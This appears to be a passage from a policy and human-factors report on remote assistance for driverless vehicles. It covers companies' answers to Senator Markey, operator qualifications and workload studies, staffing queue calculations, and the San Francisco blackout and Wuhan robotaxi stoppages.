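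Tesla's last resort would exceed the EU's 6 km/h limit for moving a stopped vehicle, and it takes control of the driving from the ADS. Waymo's tool stays within that limit, but whether it complies with EU law depends on what "fixed steering angles" means. If the agent's choice directly sets the steering angle, the tool would count as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test, regardless of the car's speed.

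Neither company offers evidence that its approach works better. Waymo reports no real-world use of its tool, and Tesla says only that remote driving happens "in rare cases". Markey's office finds Tesla's silence about the number of interventions especially worrying because its remote operators can drive the vehicles.

### Licences, training and shifts

Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines became a political issue on 4 February, when its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed it at a Senate hearing. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, as quoted in SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Waymo is the only one of the seven with operators overseas, and about half of its agents work there. The dispute is about security and whether these agents know American roads.

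Markey's office argues that a Philippine licence is no substitute for an American one, because road rules differ and operators influence how the car behaves. Waymo answers that it trains its overseas operators on local road rules, requires good English, retrains them every six months and keeps the most complex tasks for staff in the United States.

A driving licence is a rough measure of what an operator needs. It shows that someone once passed a test on the rules and could handle a car, but not that they can judge a street from camera images. Motional exempts a few agents who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, which need not affect their judgement of a lane closure. Waymo's certification for each type of request is closer to the actual job, but Waymo writes and marks those tests itself, whereas a public authority issues licences. A licence also gives the employer a driving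 record to check, which is Aurora's stated reason for requiring a licence.

Working hours vary a good deal:

- Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week.
- May Mobility's agents work seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and half an hour for lunch.
- Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours in their seats, with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break.
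- Waymo's agents work shifts of about nine hours and can log out when tired, in which case the software gives their tasks to someone else.

Aurora says it uses long shifts because its trucks need support around the clock. That explains why it needs night staff, but it doesn't show that people stay alert for 12 hours. The letters contain no data on errors by hour of shift, the obvious way to compare these arrangements.

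Training and supervision vary too. Motional's course takes about 60 days, starting in the classroom and ending with supervised work on live requests. Waymo tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months, while May Mobility uses a questionnaire before each shift to ask agents whether they are rested and sober. Waymo scores agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional scores them on completed interactions and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed is understandable when cars are waiting in traffic, but it may encourage agents to approve a plan before looking at it properly.

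### Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Agents have no assigned vehicles, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes them as "overseeing" the robotaxis, which suggests that each watches 43 cars. How busy the agents are depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes, and the ratio measures neither.

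Waymo's figures of 70 agents and 3,000 cars are consistent with very different workloads, depending on how many trips produce a request that needs an answer. The company provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours in that week, so there are about 34 trips for every hour of an agent's time. If every trip produced one such request, each agent would get one about every 106 seconds and would be busy almost constantly. If only one trip in ten did, requests would come nearly 18 minutes apart and the danger would be boredom.

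Even the true average would not show how unevenly work is spread across agents and over time. Some of the 70 agents belong to the Event Response Team and may spend an hour on a single collision. Because agents hold different certificates, one queue may be full while other agents are idle. Requests also come in bursts, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

### The figure that nobody gives

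Markey asked the companies how many remote sessions they have per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven declined to say how often their operators intervene.

Waymo withholds figures on how often its vehicles request remote help, calling them trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to expand. It also considers the number of requests irrelevant to the performance of its ADS, because the system may request context even when it could confidently proceed. May Mobility objects that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way of counting, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cites security, privacy and commercial secrecy, and Tesla cites trade secrets. Aurora writes only that the frequency "varies" and that it is confident in its procedures. Motional and Zoox give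 neither a rate nor a specific reason for omitting it.

Markey's office replies that companies that make bold claims about the safety of driverless cars should tell the public how much those cars depend on people. In its view, frequent human help would undermine the claim that the vehicles are autonomous, even if nobody steers them remotely.

Markey's original letter also cited a discrepancy that Reuters reported in 2021. A former Waymo operator said he had to "disengage" the system and intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. The two numbers may count different things, since a person can help an ADS without switching it off. If so, the discrepancy supports May Mobility's complaint about definitions at least as much as it supports Markey's suspicion.

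May Mobility is right that the figures would not be comparable today. A company whose cars request help early and often would look worse than one whose cars keep driving and request it late, although the first may well be safer. But this is a reason to agree on definitions rather than to publish nothing. Reporting the share of sessions that change the driving plan would address most of Waymo's objection, because it leaves out requests that the car resolves itself. Commercial secrecy is a better argument against publishing the figures than against giving them to a regulator in confidence.

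Outsiders cannot interpret remote operators' mistakes without knowing how often cars request help. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. Nobody outside the company can tell whether such errors occur closer to once in a thousand answers, which would be alarming, or once in ten million, which would be remarkably good. Without the request rate, it is also hard to judge whether a company has enough staff, or whether it could run ten times as many cars without ten times as many people. Waymo says that improvements to the ADS have materially reduced its requests per mile, but gives neither the original rate nor the current one.

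The companies also disclosed little about past incidents. Markey asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional answered that it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks.

### Rules on operators' qualifications and duties

Unlike France and Germany, the United States has no national rules on remote operators' qualifications. Florida requires operators to be in the United States and hold a driver's licence, according to Markey's letter. The letter lists Florida as the only state with a rule on operators' location, but relies on a 2020 paper for this.

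California already regulates some of remote operators' work. Zoox refers to a state rule on their training, and Nuro writes that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246*, state law also requires each vehicle to carry a two-way voice device through which emergency officials nearby can talk to a remote human operator, and the company must keep a dedicated telephone line for these officials.

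SB 1246, a California bill of the 2025–26 session, would require remote assistants, remote drivers and the technicians who attend incidents to be in the United States and hold a California licence of the right class, in the version analysed by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also describes a ratio rule for remote assistants in passenger services. CalMatters' summary applies the location and licence rule to remote drivers and adds that companies would need enough communications capacity for their peak number of simultaneous sessions.

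The bill's effect on Waymo depends on whether it covers remote "assistants" or only "drivers". Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so a rule for drivers alone would not affect its Philippine centres. A rule that included assistants would stop those centres from helping cars in California. The broader rule would also cause problems for agents in Arizona and Michigan, because Americans normally get their licence from the state where they live.

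The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would set a national framework for driverless trucks. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes a clause that would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to be in the United States or its territories. Aurora's specialists are already located there. According to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, the bill would also require trucks carrying placarded hazardous materials to have a human operator on board, even if they have remote support.

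Markey announced in March that he was working on his own bill, with standards for operators' location and qualifications, latency and reporting. According to his office (2026), his earlier proposal, the AV Safety Data Act, would make companies report miles travelled and unplanned stoppages. Stoppage counts would help show how often cars get stuck, but they would leave out any request that an operator answers while the car is still moving.

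Markey also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate the industry's remote operations. Since then, NHTSA's actions have mostly addressed the subject indirectly. In June it proposed brake rules that would require on-board systems to control braking in cars without pedals. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules would not allow a system that can send braking signals only from outside the vehicle. They should not affect an operator who asks the ADS to stop, since the ADS still applies the brakes.

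On 8 July NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". If companies can no longer count on a police officer to move a stranded car, they will need software that avoids the problem, field staff close by or operators with more power to move cars remotely.

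On 30 July, NHTSA opened a docket for new guidance on remote assistance and other subjects (Holland & Knight, 2026). The same package included permission for Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. NHTSA can attach conditions and update them as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox's earlier exemption, for demonstration vehicles, expressly permitted remote guidance and came with training and reporting requirements. For now, such conditions may be the quickest way to impose binding requirements on a company's remote operations, because guidance is voluntary and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes federal legislation as unlikely in the current session of Congress.

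## How does a wider range of tasks affect the operator's workload?

The companies told Senator Markey a good deal about what their remote operators may do, but little about how demanding the work is. Most of the evidence on workload comes from laboratory studies that compare ways of giving instructions to a vehicle. This evidence only partly supports DGITM's warning, because although each added action gives operators more to learn and consider, one well-chosen command can replace many small inputs.

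### Where the load comes from

Tener and Lanir (2025) point out in *Guiding, not Driving* that an operator who connects to a vehicle may not know what led to its situation. One expert who tried their interface described landing "from nowhere" and liked that it showed the traffic signs that applied to the road.

In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts to break an intervention into steps. When assisting with waypoints, the operator receives a notification, connects to the vehicle, assesses the scene, takes over, plans a path, confirms it and watches the vehicle follow it until the ADS resumes driving by itself. Most of these steps involve looking and judging rather than entering commands.

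A wider range of tasks can lengthen the operator's assessment of the situation. An operator mainly needs to see the road ahead to approve a path around traffic cones. If the operator may also order a U-turn, the view behind the vehicle matters too. Several of Tener and Lanir's participants asked for a rear camera for that manoeuvre.

The operator then has to choose a command. Hick's law describes how long people take to choose among options they already know. In simple laboratory tasks, that time grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely options. Going from four options to eight adds about as much time as going from two to four, so one more command in a long list should add very little time for an operator who already knows what each command does.

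In Tener and Lanir's study, 14 experts evaluated a prototype tablet interface with commands such as "Bypass from Left", "Reroute" and "Progress Slowly". Five wanted changes to "Progress Slowly", and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance and then stop. Four were reluctant to use a U-turn at a busy junction because it would not get the car into the traffic it needed to join.

The prototype shows only the commands that suit the problem the software has detected and puts the rest in a second tab. If the software cannot diagnose the problem, the operator has to search the full list while also working out why the car requested help. A large set of commands is therefore hardest to use in these cases.

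Switching between vehicles adds a different kind of load. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tracked participants' eyes as they handled requests from several simulated vehicles at once. Participants spent a little over 60% of their viewing time on the vehicle they were guiding and about 30% on a second one. Each time they returned to the first vehicle, they had to check what had changed.

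Operators may also switch between interfaces. Tener and Lanir propose a workstation with a steering wheel and pedals as well as the tablet, and an indicator that shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control. One participant thought a change in this indicator meant that a passenger had taken over. At a company that permits both assistance and remote driving, as Tesla does, the operator always has to know which is active, a source of confusion that a company can avoid by permitting only assistance.

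Conversation makes it harder to judge a manoeuvre, even though one relies on hearing and the other mostly on sight, because both require thought. An operator has to think about what to tell a frightened passenger as well as whether a gap is safe. Hands-free telephone calls slow drivers' reactions for much the same reason. Three of Wolf and Diermeyer's experts suggested a system that passes only relevant conversations to the operator. This would reduce the workload, but someone or something would have to decide which conversations are relevant.

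### Too little to do

Operators can also have too little work. Research on radar operators in the 1940s showed that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour. A remote operator who monitors cars that almost never need help has a similar task.

Agents who only answer requests, like Waymo's, don't have to notice problems themselves, but after a long quiet spell they still have to reach full attention within seconds. At Waymo, this might happen about every 18 minutes.

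Some additional tasks could therefore help. One of Wolf and Diermeyer's experts said that remote operation is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other work, such as monitoring the fleet. Checking whether a parked car is clean would probably suit a quiet period because the operator can stop at once, unlike during a long telephone call with a passenger. The same added task could therefore improve an operator's performance during a quiet night but harm it at rush hour.

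The interface experiments provide little evidence about boredom. Sessions in ROADS averaged 80 minutes and kept participants busy with one short trial after another. Colley and colleagues leave open whether handling one request at a time would become monotonous over a longer period.

### How researchers measure workload

Most studies use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. After a task, participants rate it on six scales:

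- mental demand, such as thinking, deciding and remembering
- physical demand
- temporal demand, meaning time pressure
- performance, or how well they think they did
- effort
- frustration

Researchers often average the six ratings. In the original method, participants also compare the scales in pairs and say which contributed more to their workload, and their answers determine each scale's weight.

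An overall workload score can hide whether a task is mentally hard or merely irritating. Mental demand is the scale closest to the cognitive load that DGITM warns about, but when a paper reports only the overall score, readers cannot tell how much mental demand contributes to a difference in workload. Participants also give their ratings after the task, so the ratings may not reflect ten frantic seconds in an otherwise calm two minutes.

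Other methods measure workload during the task, and each has its own blind spots.

| Method | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Participants' own ratings after a task | Short peaks, and load that people forget or misjudge |
| Secondary task | How well people do a small extra task, such as pressing a button at a tone | The normal workload, since the extra task adds to it |
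| Eye tracking | Where people look, how often they blink, how wide their pupils are | Whether they understood what they saw; brightness also changes the pupils |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, which increases with arousal | Whether the cause is mental effort, stress or surprise |
| Heart measures | Heart rate and the variation between beats | The effect of effort alone, since breathing, speech and movement also matter |

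Heart measures are especially problematic for remote operators because the job includes talking to passengers. Speaking changes breathing, which changes the variation between heartbeats. If an operator's readings shift during a call, it is hard to tell how much of the shift is due to mental effort rather than talking.

In ROADS, participants' workload ratings differed a lot between the ways of guiding a vehicle, but the shares of time they spent looking at each part of the screen were nearly the same. Because these shares did not reflect the differences in workload that participants felt, Colley and colleagues conclude that a finer analysis of eye movements may be necessary.

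### Choosing a path instead of drawing one

ROADS offers the clearest evidence that a higher-level command can reduce workload. Colley and colleagues had 23 people with no experience of remote control guide simulated vehicles through roadworks on a three-lane road. Each participant used a mouse and a view from above to try three methods: path planning, with up to three suggested paths to choose from; waypoint guidance; and trajectory guidance, in which they dragged the mouse to draw the path.

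One to four vehicles requested help at the same time, and the participant had 120 seconds to get all of them through the roadworks. Every participant worked through all 12 combinations of method and number of requests, in varying order. The vehicles handled speed and collision avoidance themselves but did not check whether the path led out of the roadworks.

At the standard zoom, guiding one vehicle over the full distance took at least three inputs with path planning, seven with waypoints and ten with drawing. Workload was also lowest with path planning and highest with drawing. The usability score in the table comes from a ten-question survey and runs from 0 to 100.

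| Method | Minimum inputs per vehicle | NASA-TLX (20-point scales, lower is better) | Usability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 3 | 6.06 | 82.5 |
| Waypoint guidance | 7 | 7.95 | 65.2 |
| Trajectory guidance | 10 | 9.74 | 58.5 |

All three differences in workload were statistically significant. Workload also increased with the number of simultaneous requests, from 5.50 with one request to 9.54 with four. Having operators choose instead of draw lowered the score by 3.7 points, nearly as much as reducing the requests from four to one (4.0 points). This matters for DGITM's warning because how an operator carries out an action may affect workload about as strongly as how many vehicles need help at once.

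The workload score was 38% lower for choosing than for drawing, while the minimum number of inputs was 70% lower. Percentages of a questionnaire score are only a rough guide, but workload may have fallen less than inputs because much of it came from understanding the scene, which participants had to do with every method. If so, better controls can reduce workload only to a limited extent.

The experiment favoured path planning because at least one of the suggested paths was always suitable. Participants never had to reject the whole list, whereas an operator might have to if a real vehicle's planning software performed poorly. Colley and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend path planning as the default, with waypoints for cases in which the suggestions are poor.

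A low workload score may also mean that operators have stopped checking the suggested paths. Choosing the first path that looks sensible is easy, and in ROADS it carried little risk. An experiment that included some plausible but wrong suggestions would show whether path planning remains as easy when operators have to look for errors.

### A steering wheel or a mouse

Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024), in *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, compared two ways of dividing up the driving task. In the first, the operator steered and controlled speed at the same time, as in an ordinary car. In the second, the operator set a path with waypoints and then controlled the speed along it, using either a mouse and keyboard or a stylus on a touchscreen. Both are closer to remote driving than to assistance, since the operator still controlled the vehicle's speed.

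Seven people with experience of remote control each drove a one-tenth-scale car around a track about 30 metres long without hitting anything. The median workload was 53 out of 100 with the steering wheel and 34 with mouse and keyboard. Average mental demand scores were 53 for the wheel, 36 for mouse and keyboard and 37 for the touchscreen. But the wheel was faster, with a median lap of 80 seconds, compared with 101 for mouse and keyboard and 111 for the touchscreen.

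Wolf and colleagues call the difference in workload between the wheel and the mouse significant, but they report a p-value of 0.2033, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is probably not a misprint, because their effect size of 0.514, if calculated in the usual way, corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.2 for seven people. An overall test across all three versions gave a p-value of 0.0498, just under the threshold. The result is in the same direction as that of ROADS but adds little evidence.

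Participants controlled speed with buttons on the steering wheel instead of pedals. They disliked the buttons, which were hard to reach when cornering and led to mistakes. Some of the extra workload may therefore come from poor controls rather than from steering and controlling speed at once.

Wolf and colleagues recommend separate path and speed control when there is time, and the steering wheel when finishing quickly matters most. If a car is blocking an ambulance, separate control is easier on the operator but might keep the road blocked for longer. However, the steering wheel's 20-second lead was measured on a clear, familiar track, so it is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a crowded street.

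### When an extra command adds load

ROADS and the miniature-car study gave participants one method at a time and found that some methods were easier than others. A company that widens its operators' scope, however, usually adds a method and keeps the old ones. Operators then have to remember several methods and decide which one suits the situation, and neither experiment measured this extra workload.

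Experts seem to want several methods of remote intervention. One of Tener and Lanir's participants estimated that high-level commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten and that the other three would need manual driving. Eight experts in an earlier study, which Colley and colleagues summarise, favoured a combination of sharing control with the vehicle, choosing from its suggestions and correcting its perception. Participants in ROADS also said they would like to switch between methods.

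ROADS also gives a small reason for caution about adding many features, because some participants overlooked functions that the interface already had. Some suggested that the vehicle should always be able to reverse, and one wanted the view to jump to the end of the path. These participants had received an introduction and practised until they felt confident. Real operators would get more training, but they would also have more functions to remember, including some that they might use only a few times a year.

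Whether an added command saves effort depends on how often it is useful. Suppose a new command saves an operator 30 seconds of placing waypoints but suits only one request in ten. It then saves an average of three seconds per request. If the operator spends more than three seconds considering the command each time, they lose time overall. Time is only a rough substitute for workload, but the calculation shows why a rarely useful command should stay hidden until it is relevant.

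The saving also depends on whether the vehicle handles the details itself. One of Tener and Lanir's participants distinguished commands that hand a decision to the vehicle, such as "Bypass from Left", from commands that take effect immediately, such as "Progress Slowly". An operator may have to give the second kind repeatedly while watching the traffic, which is close to driving with buttons. Adding such a command would bring back much of the work that high-level commands are meant to remove.

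The same reasoning applies to the connected traffic light at the roadworks. A single command that holds the light at red while the car passes might spare the operator from judging gaps in oncoming traffic. If the operator has to hold the light at red, watch the queue behind it and release the light at the right moment, managing the light becomes a second task. DGITM's warning is more convincing for this second design.

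### More information on the screen

New actions also tend to add new information to the display. Wolf and Diermeyer gave their nine experts a list of 57 items, from vehicle speed to oil temperature, and asked them to rate how necessary each was at each stage of an intervention, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). Five rated the items for remote driving and four for remote assistance.

On average, the ratings were only 0.22 points higher for driving. The largest differences concerned sound. During the intervention itself, the experts on driving gave sound from the cabin the maximum rating of 2, while the experts on assistance gave it 0.75. Maps, routes and trip information mattered more for assistance. Personal opinion could account for much of the difference between the groups, because they were small and made up of different people. Still, the small average difference suggests that assistants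 need nearly as much information as remote drivers, even though they do less with their hands.

In a second study, Wolf and Diermeyer tested whether showing fewer items on the display would help. In an online simulation, 36 participants guided a car along a residential street by clicking on the road. They first used a display that stayed the same throughout, then one that showed fewer items while the car was driving itself. The second display cut the average time from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds and raised the usability score from 68.5 to 76.6.

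This is weak evidence for the shorter display, because everyone used it second and in the same scenario. The two versions were also identical while participants were guiding the car, so some of the gain probably came from practice. Misclicks rose from 10 to 14, perhaps because people were hurrying through a task they already knew. Wolf and Diermeyer measured usability rather than workload, and people may like a display but still find the decision hard.

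Designers at the German Aerospace Center gave the operator more screens, with six monitors and a touchscreen. Wolf and colleagues tested an early version of this workplace with 13 control-centre professionals, who reported low workload and high usability but only medium situation awareness. The participants watched recorded videos and did not guide a vehicle. A later study of the same workplace simulated situations in which a vehicle needs help. Its 34 participants had the technical qualifications that German law requires of remote operators, and they also rated the workplace well for usability and acceptance.

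Low workload with mediocre awareness is not a good result for a safety job. Operators can feel comfortable because they understood the scene or because they overlooked the difficult part, and a workload questionnaire cannot distinguish the two. It is safer to measure awareness separately, for instance by pausing the simulation and asking where the cyclist is.

Operators often ask for more information. Tener and Lanir's experts wanted cameras they could control, a map they could move, and a view of the whole fleet or of their queue of tasks. In HAVOC, a research project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five incidents. They complained that they had too little information to control a truck properly, and they did not know when it could drive itself again. Removing information to reduce workload can therefore be counterproductive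 if operators have to guess at what is missing.

### How far the results apply to trained staff

Participants in ROADS were 24 years old on average and played video games for about 13 hours a week. They worked at a single screen, with no video delay, on a fairly straight road. Colley and colleagues describe the result as a best case, with alert and rested operators.

Training would probably narrow the gap between the methods, because drawing a path with a mouse gets easier with practice, while picking one of three lines requires little learning. Trained staff would also know which commands exist and what they do, so a longer list should add less to their workload than to a novice's. Experiments with novices may therefore overstate how much a wide scope adds to workload.

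Other differences have the opposite effect. Real operators deal with bad weather, delayed video, passengers, supervisors who score their speed, and shifts of up to 12 hours. They also know that a mistake could hurt someone. Wolf and colleagues say their participants would probably have judged risk differently with a full-sized vehicle.

Expertise in one kind of remote operation may not transfer to another. Many of Tener and Lanir's experts had learned to drive military vehicles remotely with a steering wheel, and one of them said she felt less in control when giving commands. Her reaction could reflect a weakness of commands or a habit from her earlier job. The 14 experts tested a click-through prototype of 175 still screens, in sessions of about 90 minutes without live traffic. They answered questionnaires on usability and acceptance. Tener and Lanir cite earlier work for their claim that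 commands lower cognitive load.

The ranking of methods in ROADS is more likely than the scores to hold for trained staff. A score of 6 out of 20 has no fixed meaning outside the experiment, so a company could not use it to decide how many tasks an operator can safely handle. Companies could collect better data by asking their own operators for a short workload rating after a sample of live requests, then comparing the ratings with the actions the operators used and the hour of the shift.

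### Dividing the work between people

If a wide scope is too much for one person, a company can divide the tasks among several people. DGITM's one-second rule, which keeps everything needed to react to danger with the same person, works well for remote driving. If one employee sees a child run into the road and another controls the brake, the time it takes to shout a warning could determine whether the child is hit. The rule also suits a remote assistant who keeps a finger on the stop button while watching a vehicle pass an obstacle.

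The one-second rule is too loose for ordinary remote assistance. The ADS handles anything that needs a response within a second, and the operator's work takes many seconds. Taken literally, the rule would let a company split almost all of that work between people, including decisions that clearly belong together. For example, one person could judge whether the left lane is open while another chose the path through it. The rule also does not show when a slower task, such as calming a passenger, becomes too much for someone who is also planning a manoeuvre.

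A better test for whether to divide two tasks between people may be whether both require the same knowledge of the scene. Choosing a lane and approving a path both require the operator to know where the cones and the cyclist are, so one person should do both. Booking a replacement taxi requires almost none of this knowledge, so a colleague can do it. A call from the police is harder to assign, because the officer may mention a closed street that affects the route. A colleague who takes the call would need a quick and reliable way to tell the operator, such as marking the street on a shared map.

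Researchers have also proposed dividing the work by role. In a scheme that Colley and colleagues summarise, a coordinator keeps an overview of all incidents, one kind of operator controls individual vehicles remotely and another manages a fleet. The scheme is a first proposal, but the coordinator could take over a call when an operator is in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre.

None of these studies compared one operator with two on the same incident, so the benefit of splitting tasks is still only a reasonable assumption. The drawbacks are easier to predict. The second operator also has to understand the situation, and the two have to keep each other informed as it changes. A company also needs enough staff on duty for a colleague to be free when a call comes in. On a quiet night, both operators may then have too little to do.

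## How many vehicles can one operator support?

The number of vehicles that one operator can support depends mainly on how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes. Multiplying both by the size of the fleet gives the work arriving, expressed as the number of operators it keeps busy:

Work arriving = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × handling time in hours

Dividing the result by the number of operators on duty gives the share of time they are busy. Handling time includes everything the operator does for a request, from looking at the scene to watching the vehicle set off again.

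Waymo has a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty. If each vehicle made one request per hour and each request took 60 seconds (both figures are invented for this example), the requests would keep 50 agents constantly busy, so the 70 on duty would be busy 71% of the time.

If Waymo then gave its agents extra tasks that added 30 seconds to the average request, there would be enough work for 75 operators, five more than are on duty. The queue would grow for as long as requests kept arriving at that rate. A five-minute conversation with a passenger in one request out of ten would raise the average by the same 30 seconds. DGITM warns about the operator's cognitive load, but a wider scope also makes vehicles in the queue wait longer, even if each operator finds the added task easy.

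A rise in requests can create a backlog much faster than an increase in handling time. If handling time stays at 60 seconds but the number of requests doubles, 100 arrive each minute and the operators can handle 70. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, compared with about 67 under the longer handling time, and the newest will wait about 8.6 minutes. If the request rate then returned to normal, the operators would still need half an hour to clear the backlog, because 50 new requests would arrive each minute and the backlog would shrink by only 20.

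### Why waits rise so steeply

Requests arrive unevenly. When several come at once, some have to wait, even if the operators are idle at other times. Waits get longer as operators get busier. For a single operator who is busy a share *u* of the time, a standard formula gives the average wait as the average handling time multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*). If requests take one minute on average, the average wait is one minute when the operator is busy 50% of the time, nine minutes at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%.

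A large pool of operators can run much closer to its limit than a small one, because someone is usually free. The table applies Erlang's formula, developed for telephone exchanges, to the same 3,000 vehicles, 70 operators and 60-second requests. The formula assumes that requests are independent and that any operator can answer any request.

| Requests per vehicle-hour | Share of time busy | Average wait for an operator |
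|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 71% | Far below a second |
| 1.2 | 86% | About 1 second |
| 1.3 | 93% | About 5 seconds |
| 1.38 | 99% | About 50 seconds |
| 1.4 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

The first 30% rise in requests hardly affects the wait here, but a further 6% rise makes it ten times as long. A manager who watched only the average wait would get very little warning of this increase.

If Waymo instead assigned 43 vehicles to each agent, the agents would be just as busy, but the average wait would be about two and a half minutes. This is a good reason for Waymo to use a common pool and to take care with actions that only specialists can perform. If only a few agents are certified for an action, requests for it go to a much smaller pool, where waits are longer even when the agents are equally busy.

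### When many vehicles ask at once

Erlang's formula fails when requests have a common cause. Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, point out that nobody can estimate peaks in operators' work without knowing whether faults on different vehicles are independent. They note that faults may accumulate during large-scale weather events. Power cuts and faulty software updates could have the same effect, and an attacker might cause a surge deliberately.

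In the example above, 20 of the 70 operators are spare on average. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, 829 Waymo cars were in the area without power at some point. If all of them had been there at once, one extra one-minute request per car every 41 minutes would have occupied all 20 spare operators. A robotaxi in city traffic can reach many junctions in that time.

### The San Francisco blackout

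The outage began at 1:09 pm on Saturday 20 December and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers, according to the utility's account in Smart Cities Dive (2025). The utility attributed it to a substation fire. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo (2026) gives the most detailed account of the robotaxis in a filing that answers questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 pm, their requests for an agent's confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion.

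Waymo does not explain why the surge came at that hour. The sun had just set, so poor light may have made the junctions harder for the software to interpret, but heavier traffic could also have contributed.

Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 pm it suspended its service and sent cars to park or return to their depots. The figure of more than 7,000 dark signals crossed comes from Waymo's blog post of 23 December, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. According to the post, Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. By December its fleet had grown to more than 2,500 vehicles, and about a third of that number were in the blackout area at some point.

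Between noon and 11 pm, the cars in that area made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although there were nearly two stops per car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved vehicles 62 times.

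Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. At a hearing of city supervisors on 2 March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Without durations, a car that blocks a junction for three minutes counts the same as one that blocks it for an hour.

The city recorded some of the consequences. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car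 themselves, while Waymo knows of two. The city believes its count is too low because its staff had more urgent work than documenting incidents.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. A suspension prevents new trips, but cars already on the road still have to cross dark junctions to reach a parking place or depot. The backlog also takes time to clear, as in the invented example. Waymo would probably have had to act well before 5:55 pm to prevent much of the disruption.

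Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and SFMTA believes they spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. DGITM counts such calls as a related task, but according to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing, as quoted by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This directly addresses the requests that caused the backlog, but it would help less in a flood or an earthquake,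 when the cars would send different requests.

### Other stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors could open, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries.

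In San Francisco the cars waited because the operators were too busy, but in Wuhan the cars apparently stopped before the demand for human help rose. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes one passenger who was stranded on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides and called repeatedly from the car's screen, only for the system to cut off the calls. More staff might have reassured the passengers sooner, but whether they could have moved the cars depends on what had failed.

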